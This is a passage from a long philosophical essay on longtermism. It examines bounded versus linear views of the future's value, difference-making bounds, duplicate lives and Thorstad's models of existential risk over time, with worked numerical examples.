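Forethought points out that the limit must fall within a fairly narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it but high enough that humanity has not nearly reached it already. If H were 1, one more century like the present would secure 76 per cent of all achievable value, leaving little to protect. If H were a billion, a century of common-sense utopia would secure about one part in 40 million.

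A suitable upper limit, H, is harder to find once duration is taken into account. If H is 10 present-world centuries, common-sense utopia for a single century, followed by extinction, is 98.7 per cent as good as the same utopia for a billion years. Few people who find common-sense utopia so attractive would accept this, since they presumably imagine it lasting. If it instead lasts for a million years and reaches half of the upper limit only at the end, H has to be about 455,000 present-world centuries, and survival is worth about 228,000.

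A defender could also apply the limit of 10 to each century separately and add up the centuries. A billion years of common-sense utopia would then be worth almost 100 million. In both versions a civilisation of modest size has most of the value, but survival is worth far more than a few present-world centuries. To keep the value of survival that low, a defender must hold that extra time adds as little value as extra space.

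The past raises a similar problem. If human history has contained as much wellbeing as ten centuries of the present world, and that wellbeing counts towards a limit of 10, humanity has already achieved 7.6 and survival could add at most 2.4.

### Whether the limit can apply to humanity alone

The limit also has to be a difference-making bound, which applies only to the value humanity adds. A limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference if alien civilisations are common, because humanity's contribution would be so small that its value would still grow roughly in proportion to its size. But difference-making bounds conflict with a widely accepted principle of choice called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. People who want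 the world to be as good as possible should never choose a dominated option.

In this invented case, a difference-making bound leads to that choice. Some unknown fact about nature, equally likely to be true or false, determines both how much wellbeing exists elsewhere in the universe and whether humanity's riskier plan works. All figures are in present-world centuries.

| Plan | If the fact is true, with 0 elsewhere | If it is false, with 10 elsewhere |
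|---|---|---|
| Steady: humanity adds 6 either way | Universe has 6 | Universe has 16 |
| Risky: humanity adds 16 or nothing | Universe has 16 | Universe has 10 |

Under both plans, the universe has a 50 per cent chance of a value of 16. Otherwise its value is 10 under the risky plan and only 6 under the steady plan, so the risky plan dominates. But if H is 10 and applies only to humanity's contribution, the steady plan is worth 5.4 and the risky plan 4.6, because on this view the last part of the 16 adds little.

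Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, trace conflicts of this kind to a confusion about benevolence, which is fundamentally a wish for the world to be better. Wanting to make a difference usually leads to the same choices as that wish, and Greaves accepts in a talk on the paper that it can usefully direct attention to what people control. But when combined with risk aversion, the desire to make a difference can lead to different choices.

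It can also lead a group to defeat its own purpose. Imagine a thousand distant civilisations, each of which can either add 6 for certain or take an independent 50 per cent chance of adding 16. With a difference-making bound of 10, each would choose the safe option, for a total of 6,000. If they all gambled, the total would almost certainly be close to 8,000.

One repair, proposed in the forum post *Better difference-making views*, is to rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options. In the example above, this means comparing the plans' worse results, 10 for the risky plan and 6 for the steady one, and then their better results, 16 for both. The risky plan then comes out better, as it should. The post also proposes that people should not automatically measure the difference they make against inaction. With most of these repairs, though, the choice between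 two options can depend on whether a third is available.

A defender could instead give up the claim to impartial benevolence and say that people have a special responsibility for what humanity makes of its own future. This position is coherent, but it is no longer a theory of how good the universe is.

### How goods and bads combine

A large civilisation will probably contain some suffering as well as a great deal of happiness, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. Let g be the quantity of goods, such as flourishing lives, and b the quantity of bads, such as lives of suffering, measured so that one unit of each cancels out at small scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two rules:

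- Separate aggregation: V = f(g) − f(b). Goods and bads each pass through the bounded function before the subtraction. (A version can also use a steeper function for bads.)
- Joint aggregation: V = f(g − b). The subtraction comes first, and only the net total passes through the function.

Separate and joint aggregation can rank the same futures differently. Suppose one future has 10 units of goods and 1 of bads, another has 5 units of goods and no bads, and f is the tanh curve with a limit of 4. On separate aggregation, the first future is worth 2.97 and the second 3.39, so the second is better. On joint aggregation, the first is better because it is worth 3.91, while the second is still worth 3.39.

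Under separate aggregation, a view that seems easy to satisfy requires a very large civilisation to be nearly perfect. Suppose that common-sense utopia around one star reaches half of the upper limit on value and, by symmetry, a star system of equally intense suffering reaches half of the lower limit. If humanity settles all 10^22 star systems and all but one flourish, the goods are already practically at their limit and can't rise to compensate for the bad system, so it halves the value of the whole future. With the tanh curve, two bad systems leave a fifth of the value, and ten leave about three parts in 100,000.

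Joint aggregation avoids this because a few bad systems hardly change the net total. But if a future contains a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads, they cancel out, and the future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star then makes it mostly-great. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures for the accessible universe, this adds one star system to about 10^18. They call this scale-tipping, and find it hard to believe that such a small change in the balance could matter so much.

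In the discussion below MacAskill and finm's post, a commenter called OscarD proposes a rule that avoids scale-tipping:

V = average wellbeing × f(number of individuals)

In the example with two million galaxies, average wellbeing is about zero. One more happy star system hardly changes the average or the number of individuals, so the value of the future stays near zero. MacAskill agrees that this works and says the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed a view of this type. He adds that the view still needs a difference-making bound, still makes the value of one region depend on others, and probably gives near-term extinction a very positive expected value. OscarD accepts that these are serious weaknesses and himself favours the linear view.

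OscarD's objection to separate aggregation may be more useful to a defender. Adding up goods and bads separately requires choosing a unit. If the units are whole lives, a happy life that includes some toothache counts as a good. If they are moments, every toothache counts as a bad, and over a long enough period even common-sense utopia would contain enough of them to greatly reduce its value. The value of the future therefore depends on a choice that seems arbitrary, which is a reason to aggregate goods and bads jointly and look for another way to avoid scale-tipping.

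### When a low limit favours extinction

So far we have assumed that the curve for bads has the same shape as the curve for goods. Forethought doubts that it can, and gives the example of Common-sense Infernotopia, a future in which the Solar System's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can leave this future as it is, or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. That threshold seems at least roughly right. A larger hell seems worse in proportion to its size, even though a utopia ten times as large does not seem ten times as good.

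If goods have a low limit and bads have none, the expected value of survival may be negative. Let common-sense utopia be worth about 1, close to the upper limit, and let a hell around one star be worth −1. The worst future would fill all 10^22 star systems with suffering. If its probability is p, and every other surviving future is as good as it can be, survival is worth about

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10^22

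This is negative whenever p is more than about one in 10^22. Hardly anyone could be confident that p is smaller than that, and no safeguard could plausibly reduce it that far. Forethought concludes that someone with this view may have to rank working towards human extinction among the best options. On the linear view, survival is worth having as long as excellent futures are more likely than equally extreme terrible ones.

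The upper limit also loses some of its theoretical appeal if badness has no limit. It was meant to stop tiny chances of enormous prizes from deciding everything, but a St Petersburg game with doubling quantities of suffering would still have an infinitely bad expected result, so people who set no limit on badness should accept any finite loss to avoid playing.

A lower limit on value would solve both problems but create serious new ones. In a world already near that limit, further suffering makes things almost no worse. Under separate aggregation, it could then be worth adding an arbitrarily large amount of suffering in return for a small quantity of goods. Under joint aggregation, it could be worth taking a coin toss between far more suffering and just enough goods to make up for the suffering that already exists.

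A defender might set the lower limit at 1,000 times the size of the upper one. Survival would then have positive expected value if the chance of the worst future were below about one in a thousand. This keeps most of the difference between good and bad, but the only reason to choose 1,000 is that it gives an acceptable answer. A non-consequentialist can also accept that extinction has a higher expected value and still hold that killing everyone, or letting everyone die, is wrong. But this reply does not make the expected value of survival positive, and unless it is positive, the view itself gives no reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

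### How far to trust intuitions about cosmic scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why common-sense utopia might seem more complete than it is. People often believe that one attainable thing would make their lives almost perfect, but when they get it, they adjust and notice how much is still missing. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might do the same. Or they might never notice, because a civilisation's being small need not make anyone already alive worse off, and later generations could even engineer themselves to be content with little.

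Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that experience and theory do little to constrain judgements about the far future, which leaves plenty of room for bias. A defender of the modest-civilisation view can raise the same problem for Moorhouse and MacAskill's own examples. Nobody has experienced a million galaxies of suffering, and someone who distrusts the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly complete should also distrust the feeling that one more star system can't make a decisive difference. Supporters of the linear view can reply that they start from familiar cases, where saving two people seems twice as good as saving one, but extending that pattern to 10^22 star systems is also a guess.

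This reply weakens the complaint about scale-tipping and, to some extent, the claim that hells grow worse in proportion to their size. It doesn't answer the objection from stochastic dominance, because the example above uses no number larger than 16, and the same conflict can arise in a choice that affects a single village.

Anyone who remains unsure has to give each view some weight, and the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with equal confidence in three views: one with no limits, one with limits on both good and bad, and one with a limit only on good. They compare two options:

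- The safer option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split evenly between the best future and extinction.
- The bolder option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

If all three views treat the difference in value between extinction and the best future as equally large, the safer option is much better than the bolder one, which is far worse than extinction. If the views are instead matched in pairs, using the judgements each pair shares, the bolder option is better.

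Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because discovering more galaxies would sharply reduce the weight it gives the unbounded view, even in choices about familiar quantities. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which would have made the best future on the unbounded view over a billion times better. To keep the step from extinction to that future the same size, someone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in any choice about familiar quantities.

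## The view that value levels off, but far above the present

In the 2025 online symposium that Tremlett organised, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, questioned whether the shape of the value–resources curve matters much in itself. He assumed that the curve bends for a population of constant size, with each addition of resources doing less good than the one before. But he thought the key question was whether humanity could reach futures many orders of magnitude better than the present, and a curve that flattens still allows such futures if it flattens high enough.

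MacAskill agreed in principle, but replied that people who accept an upper limit do so because of common-sense intuitions. Those intuitions imply a limit that is very low on a cosmic scale. He thought a common-sense utopia within the Solar System would already be more than halfway to that limit.

### How high common sense allows the limit to be

A limit that is low on a cosmic scale can still be far above the present. The utopia MacAskill described in the symposium lasts about five billion years, until the Sun leaves its red giant phase. If each century of it contains as much wellbeing as 25 present-world centuries, as in the earlier example, the whole period contains the wellbeing of 1.25 billion present-world centuries. On the tanh curve, the value of that much wellbeing is more than half the limit whenever H is below about 2.3 billion.

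MacAskill's judgement therefore sets an upper limit on H but no lower one. Someone who shares it could set H at two billion, in which case the utopia would be worth about 1.1 billion present-world centuries. Even the best use of every reachable star would then be less than twice as good as the utopia.

He also found it problematic to give up the utopia for a 10 per cent chance of one 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Refusing that gamble requires only that H be below about 13 billion. An H as low as 10 also requires believing that a utopia lasting billions of years is hardly better than one lasting a century, which the intuition about gambles doesn't support. MacAskill said in the same discussion that diminishing value weakens the case for longtermism a bit, but nowhere near enough to defeat it.

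Even with this reply, Mogensen still needs to explain why value would level off at one point rather than another. Another participant, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John, thought a cap of 10^12 people would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars".

Mogensen did offer a reason to think value has some limit, which MacAskill accepted. The axioms of expected utility theory require a limit if gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes. Without one, someone could construct a St Petersburg game with infinite expected value. The continuity axiom requires some gamble between that game and extinction to be exactly as good as common-sense utopia. But any nonzero chance of playing the game has infinite expected value, so no such gamble exists. This proof doesn't depend on intuitions about modest civilisations. It also works equally well for a limit of 10 and a limit of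 10^30, so the height of the limit needs a separate argument.

### Whether repeated lives add value

A limit on value would seem less arbitrary if it came from a limit on something else, such as the number of possible distinct lives. David Manheim, who also took part in the symposium, suggested that very similar lives might add less value than very different ones. If an exact copy of a life adds nothing, total value can't exceed the combined value of all the distinct lives worth living.

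The number of distinct worthwhile lives depends on how different two lives must be to count separately. For example, if lives can differ in n yes-or-no respects that matter, and every combination makes a worthwhile life, then there are 2^n distinct worthwhile lives.

| Respects that matter | Distinct lives | As a multiple of today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.6 × 10^9 | About 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 140,000 |
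| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

The argument supports a high limit only if fairly small differences between lives matter. If one different conversation makes a life distinct, 100 is far too few and the limit is probably beyond anything humanity could reach. If only broad kinds of life count, people alive today may already have lived a good share of them.

The view also needs the premise that copies add little value, which has an odd consequence for suffering. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification). He defends Duplication with the case of someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification, the copy would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason against making it. Torture would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed in another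 galaxy.

Current evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure that would not have existed anyway. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that people can still affect what experiences there are.

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table. A surgeon swaps their parts one by one until all the matter has changed sides. No single swap moves the person across the table, so Zuboff concludes that the person was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that, whatever this implies about personal identity, there can still be two experiences throughout.

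On a mailing list, Bruno dismissed the argument from an infinite universe as "wishful thinking". He thought ethics could survive in a world where every experience occurs, because some histories would still be rarer than others. But if it matters how often an experience occurs, repetitions matter too, so Bruno in effect concedes much of what Bostrom argued for.

Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting each of its wires lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. The two halves can then work independently, and he concludes that there are now two minds. If every copy counts in full, an engineer could double the happiness in the computer just by adding the insulation. Someone who finds this too easy a way to improve the world can accept that there are two experiences but deny that the second is worth as much as the first.

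MacAskill (2026), in *The Saturation View*, develops a theory of this kind with Christian Tarsney. On this theory, the value of a life depends both on how good it is for the person living it and on how many similar lives there are. Near-duplicates add less and less value, so the combined value of lives of any one kind approaches a limit. Because there are only so many kinds of experience, total value has an upper limit too. The theory is partly a response to what Forethought calls "Monoculture Recommendation", the problem that many theories imply that the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to fill the universe with replicas of a few kinds of being. MacAskill proposed the theory a year after his exchange with Mogensen, and its limit on value does not depend on how complete common-sense utopia seems.

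A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why the value of repeated lives should approach a ceiling, when it could instead grow like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without limit. The distinction matters for gambles with unlimited prizes, but much less for the futures humanity could reach, because a logarithm rises so little over that range.

*The Reified Referent*, a response on the EA Forum, accepts that variety could be useful, for instance by helping a civilisation explore, but questions whether it is valuable in itself. If variety is valuable only as a means, then once a civilisation has all the variety it needs, each extra copy of a good life counts in full, and total value grows in proportion to the number of good lives instead of levelling off.

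Suffering is probably the hardest case for any theory that discounts copies, because few people would accept that torturing the thousandth identical victim is almost harmless. But if copied suffering counts in full while each further copy of the same happiness adds less value, there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, which can again make the expected value of survival negative.

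### What a large universe does to the curve

If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's part of the curve can be almost straight for a different reason. On non-additive theories, the value of the world is not simply a sum of separate contributions. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) find that many of these theories come to agree with an additive one when the background population (beings whose lives our choices do not affect) is large enough.

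The average view shows how this works. Suppose the universe contains N lives with average wellbeing a, and humanity adds n lives with average wellbeing w. The overall average then changes by

n × (w − a) ÷ (N + n)

If N is far larger than n, doubling n hardly changes the denominator, so twice as many people make almost twice the difference. With no background population, the average would be w however many people lived. If beings elsewhere are on average better off than humans, w − a is negative, and on the average view a larger human future makes the universe worse, almost in proportion to its size.

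A bounded version of the total view could use the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is total wellbeing divided by the upper limit for the universe. Starting from zero, adding 0.001 to x raises the value by 0.0009995, and adding 0.002 raises it by 0.0019980, which is 1.999 times as much, compared with exactly 2 times on a straight line. If everything humanity could ever do is this small compared with the limit, the bounded and linear views will imply the same choice in almost every case.

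A large background population does not guarantee that the value of humanity's contribution is nearly linear. On the same exponential curve, if the rest of the universe has already brought x to 1,000, every later gain shrinks by the same enormous factor, so the ratios between gains stay the same. Adding 0.002 is still worth 1.999 times as much as adding 0.001, but adding 2 is worth only 1.37 times as much as adding 1, whatever the background. On the curve f(x) = x ÷ (1 + x), which also never exceeds 1, a background of 1,000 raises that second ratio from 1.33 to 1.998. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity's contribution is nearly linear because bending curves look straight over small intervals. This requires the interval to be small compared with the stretch over which the curve bends, which on the exponential curve requires a very high limit.

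People who apply the limit to the whole universe have another reason to set it high. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, worried that views on which each further being matters less would lead people to favour beings whose moral status is most certain. Suppose x is 0 if only humans matter and 10 if animals and aliens matter too. On the exponential curve, helping a human is worth about 22,000 times as much in the first case as in the second, so even someone who gives the first case a probability of only one per cent would make most decisions as though it were true. If the limit is a thousand times higher, x is 0.01 in the second case, and helping a human is worth only about one per cent more in the first case than in the second.

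All of this requires a background population that is large but finite. If the universe contains infinite wellbeing, a bounded function of the total is already at its limit, and no action can raise it.

The large-world argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated lives add little. In a big enough universe, lives very like ours may already exist many times over, in which case humanity could add almost nothing by creating more. Someone who wants the value of survival to come from distinct lives would probably have to count only the lives in humanity's domain. That gives a difference-making bound, which conflicts with stochastic dominance.

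### How high the limit has to be

A project's break-even point depends on what the same money could do elsewhere. As an illustration with assumed inputs, suppose that a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, and count one present-world century as eight billion lives. If the money instead lowers existential risk by Δp, and survivors come close to the upper limit, its expected benefit is 8,000,000,000 × H × Δp lives. The two uses of the money are equally good when

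H = 200,000 ÷ (8,000,000,000 × Δp)

H has to be only 2.5 if a billion dollars cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, but 25,000 if it cuts the risk by 1 in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for particular causes cover an even wider range.

| Use of $1 billion | Fall in risk | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and policy | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1 in 500 million | 12,500 |
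| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 360 billion | 9 million |

The first row depends on guesses about how far money can reduce the risk from AI. If those guesses are right, the case for spending the money this way does not require astronomical value, or even a future much better than the present. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 people now alive, which is already two-fifths of what the alternative would achieve. Cutting it by 1 in a billion would save an expected eight, so nearly the whole case would then depend on later generations.

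The calculation generously assumes that surviving civilisations come close to the limit. If only one in ten did and the others achieved almost nothing, each break-even figure would be ten times higher. AI work would then break even at an H of 25, which is still modest, while asteroid detection would break even at 90 million.

The break-even point also rises as people use up the best opportunities. Greaves and Tarsney think that philanthropists, policymakers and talented individuals can all now find extremely valuable ways to reduce the risk. Suppose that the first billion dollars cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, but that after years of heavy spending another billion cuts it by only 1 in a billion. Someone who sets H at 1,000 should support the first project and oppose the last, because at some point between them the money would start to do more good by saving lives directly. On the linear view,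 with 10^22 star systems to fill, spending should continue far beyond that point.

Like Jones, MacAskill used the official American value of about $10 million per life. In the symposium, he calculated that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. By the same method, with about 340 million Americans, reducing that risk by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about $34 billion to them, well above the $1 billion it costs in the example. Reducing it by 1 in a billion would be worth only $3.4 million.

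Others in the discussion doubted that the $10 million figure could support this argument. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and suspected they mainly want to avoid blame. Tremlett thought the figure was a standard for choosing between ordinary investments and made little sense for extinction. The break-even calculation avoids this problem because it compares lives with lives and uses dollars only to measure each project's cost.

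### Whether our universe is too small

Wei Dai, who writes on the discussion site LessWrong, has suggested that our universe may contain too few resources for wasting them to matter much, even to someone who gives total utilitarianism considerable weight. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) restates his 2014 argument that a total utilitarian should once have agreed to trade influence in a universe like ours for influence in much larger ones, and so might now act as if that trade had happened.

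In his example, Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares only about herself, do not yet know how big the universe is. They think it equally likely that it can support about 10^120 computing operations or unimaginably more. They agree that if it is small, Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom gladly accepts because $100,000 could do incomparably more good in the large universe than $1 million could in the small one.

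Wei Dai applies this bargain to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed handling such doubt with an imaginary parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. The delegates who care most about astronomical numbers would trade their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Physicists now think our universe can support only about 10^120 operations, so those delegates would have few votes left here.

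The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal, so the argument works only if people should keep bargains they would have made before learning the facts. Many theories of rational choice deny this. The argument also depends on the parliament choosing one policy for all time, because if it meets afresh for each decision, the delegates have no earlier deal to honour. Wei Dai left the question open and admitted that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste.

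He also considered what total utilitarians should do if they reject the bargain but still think bigger universes offer more value. Our universe might be a simulation inside a far richer one, which our descendants could learn to influence or even enter. Because a philosophical mistake could waste that chance, he wants civilisation to become much better at philosophy before it tries.

If H is a billion, a richer universe would add little value, because the star systems already within reach could bring humanity close to the limit. Delegates for this view would have no reason to sell their votes in our universe and might buy some from the linear view's delegates. If Wei Dai's bargain is binding, it would therefore shift influence here towards views on which value levels off. On some of these views, the limit is so low that only cheap reductions in risk are worthwhile, but a limit of a billion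 would still justify far more expensive ones.

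## The view that the expected future is modest even if vast futures are possible

Even if a civilisation spread across the accessible universe would be worth 10^22 present-world centuries, humanity would have to survive every century until it got there. Preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't prevent one that might come in the next, so the value of preventing it depends on how long humanity can expect to last afterwards.

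In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses this point against people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad takes 20 per cent per century as the pessimist's figure. He grants the total view and that we should maximise expected value, so he and the pessimists disagree about how risk accumulates over time, not about ethics.

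### Why a higher risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable

Thorstad starts from a Simple Model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

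v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent, this is only 4v. At 0.1 per cent it is 999v.

Now suppose some project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. If humanity does get through, it has this century's value plus the expected value of what follows, which is v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or v ÷ r. So

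gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

A pessimist sees more danger to remove but also expects less value afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of value, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and removing it altogether is worth only one century.

If we instead compare cuts of a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about risk makes the gain smaller. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by one point is worth 0.5v.

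If v is one present-world century and r is 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth five present-world centuries. It then hardly matters whether the upper limit on value, H, is a thousand or a trillion, because humanity probably won't last long enough to approach either.

A gain of f × v is still large if the cut in risk is substantial. A 10 per cent cut is worth as much as ten years of life for the whole world. But the linear view was also supposed to justify projects that reduce the risk by a minute amount. If a project removes one trillionth of this century's risk, and a century contains eight billion lives, its expected benefit is 0.008 of a life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

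### Growth and lasting protection

Later centuries might be much better than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If value rises linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv ÷ r. If value rises with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r) ÷ r². If it rises with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement, the cut is worth fv(r² − 6r + 6) ÷ r³.

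| Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth increases the value of the cut in every column, but the increase is far larger for someone who thinks the risk is low. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth will happen. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and cubic growth would require settlers to start soon and keep setting out in every direction for many centuries.

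The expected value of the future depends heavily on when any big increase in value comes. Suppose existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century forever, and the value of a century jumps from v to a million v. If the jump comes after ten centuries, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of reaching it, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 10,700v. If it comes after a hundred centuries, the chance is about one in five billion and the same cut is worth 0.1v. So a high constant risk keeps the expected future modest only if the big increase in value comes late or never.

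If value grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite. At a 20 per cent risk per century, this happens once value grows by 25 per cent a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last for ever. At 2.1 per cent a year, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that growth in wealth isn't the same as growth in value, since Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but probably not a million times better off.

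Perhaps today's efforts could also lower the risk in later centuries, for instance by founding lasting institutions. Removing all risk for N centuries adds Nv, so an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for 500 years would add five centuries. An action that cut the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever would be worth

f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r

If the risk is 20 per cent, permanently cutting it by 10 per cent is worth 0.56v and permanently cutting it by 90 per cent is worth 45v. Reaching 5,000v would take a permanent cut of 99.9 per cent. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today could have such an effect millions of years from now.

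### If the danger is temporary

The remaining possibility is that risk falls for other reasons. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations on many worlds discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to control these technologies and pass safely through a "time of perils". In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s, for good. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth v(1 − s) ÷ s. Cutting this century's risk by f is worth

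fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of being safe.

Cutting a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe this century by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, the future after this century has an expected value of 9,999v, where v is the value of one century, so the cut is worth about 200v. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the same cut is worth 0.1v, or 2,000 times less.

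| Value of the same cut | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later risk 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Later risk 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| Later risk 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk produces a very large gain only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad gives the example of someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of a weekend, and who should spend heavily on protection. Someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

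In this model, pessimism about the present can strengthen the case for acting. If the danger lasts only this century, the gain from reaching safety is proportional to r, the risk per century, so a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth about ten times as much as a 10 per cent cut in a 2 per cent risk. If the danger lasts N centuries, that gain is largest when r is 1/N. Risk in later centuries lowers the value of acting now, but someone can be very worried about this century without expecting the danger to last.

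### Will the risk fall?

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how far such virtues could lower existential risk. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population started to care about everyone, it would become responsible for 20 times as many people and might take existential risk 20 times as seriously. But reducing the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would require a 2,000-fold fall. He also doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are.

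Settling other planets would protect humanity from some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Pessimists worry mainly about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and a few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning of a spreading catastrophe, but Thorstad expects humanity to need many millennia to reach that stage.

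He takes the economic argument more seriously. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety:

consumption = A^α × workers making consumer goods

safety = B^α × workers making safety

risk = δ × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

Here A and B are the levels of technology in the two sectors, and the Greek letters are constants. As in Jones's model, people become more cautious as they grow richer, so they have reason to move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for centuries. But if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, and doesn't raise risk much faster than safety lowers it, the best policy eventually makes risk fall exponentially towards zero, which gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

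Thorstad objects that the risks that worry pessimists come mainly from technology, not consumption. Technology also drives the safety sector, and some safety research is itself dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because the same technology could direct one at the Earth. Aschenbrenner's proof also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. In practice, a country that makes the whole world safer gets only part of the benefit, so each country prefers to leave the work to others. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on survival.

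These are good reasons not to treat Aschenbrenner's result as a forecast, but they don't show that risk will stay high. Human beings have existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible if the risk of extinction had been 20 per cent per century. If the risk is that high now, it has risen sharply, which means it can change a great deal. New technologies may raise it further, as Thorstad suspects. Or the danger may come mainly from the transition to a few new technologies, in which case those who survive the transition would be much safer.

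AI could be such a case. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single agent able to manage the remaining risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many of the pessimists he addresses regard AI as one of the main dangers. But if the agent had bad values, its permanent dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe.

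### How likely the fall has to be

In 2022, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later version he says that it isn't well supported. Someone can agree with both judgements and still find that the hypothesis provides most of the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that risk stays at 20 per cent for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent after this century. A 10 per cent cut now is worth

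0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 200v ≈ 20v

Even if the drop in risk has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the cut is still worth about 2v, 20 times what it would be worth with no chance of the drop. A critic who holds that the expected future is modest has to be very confident either that risk won't fall soon or that a safe future would be modest too.

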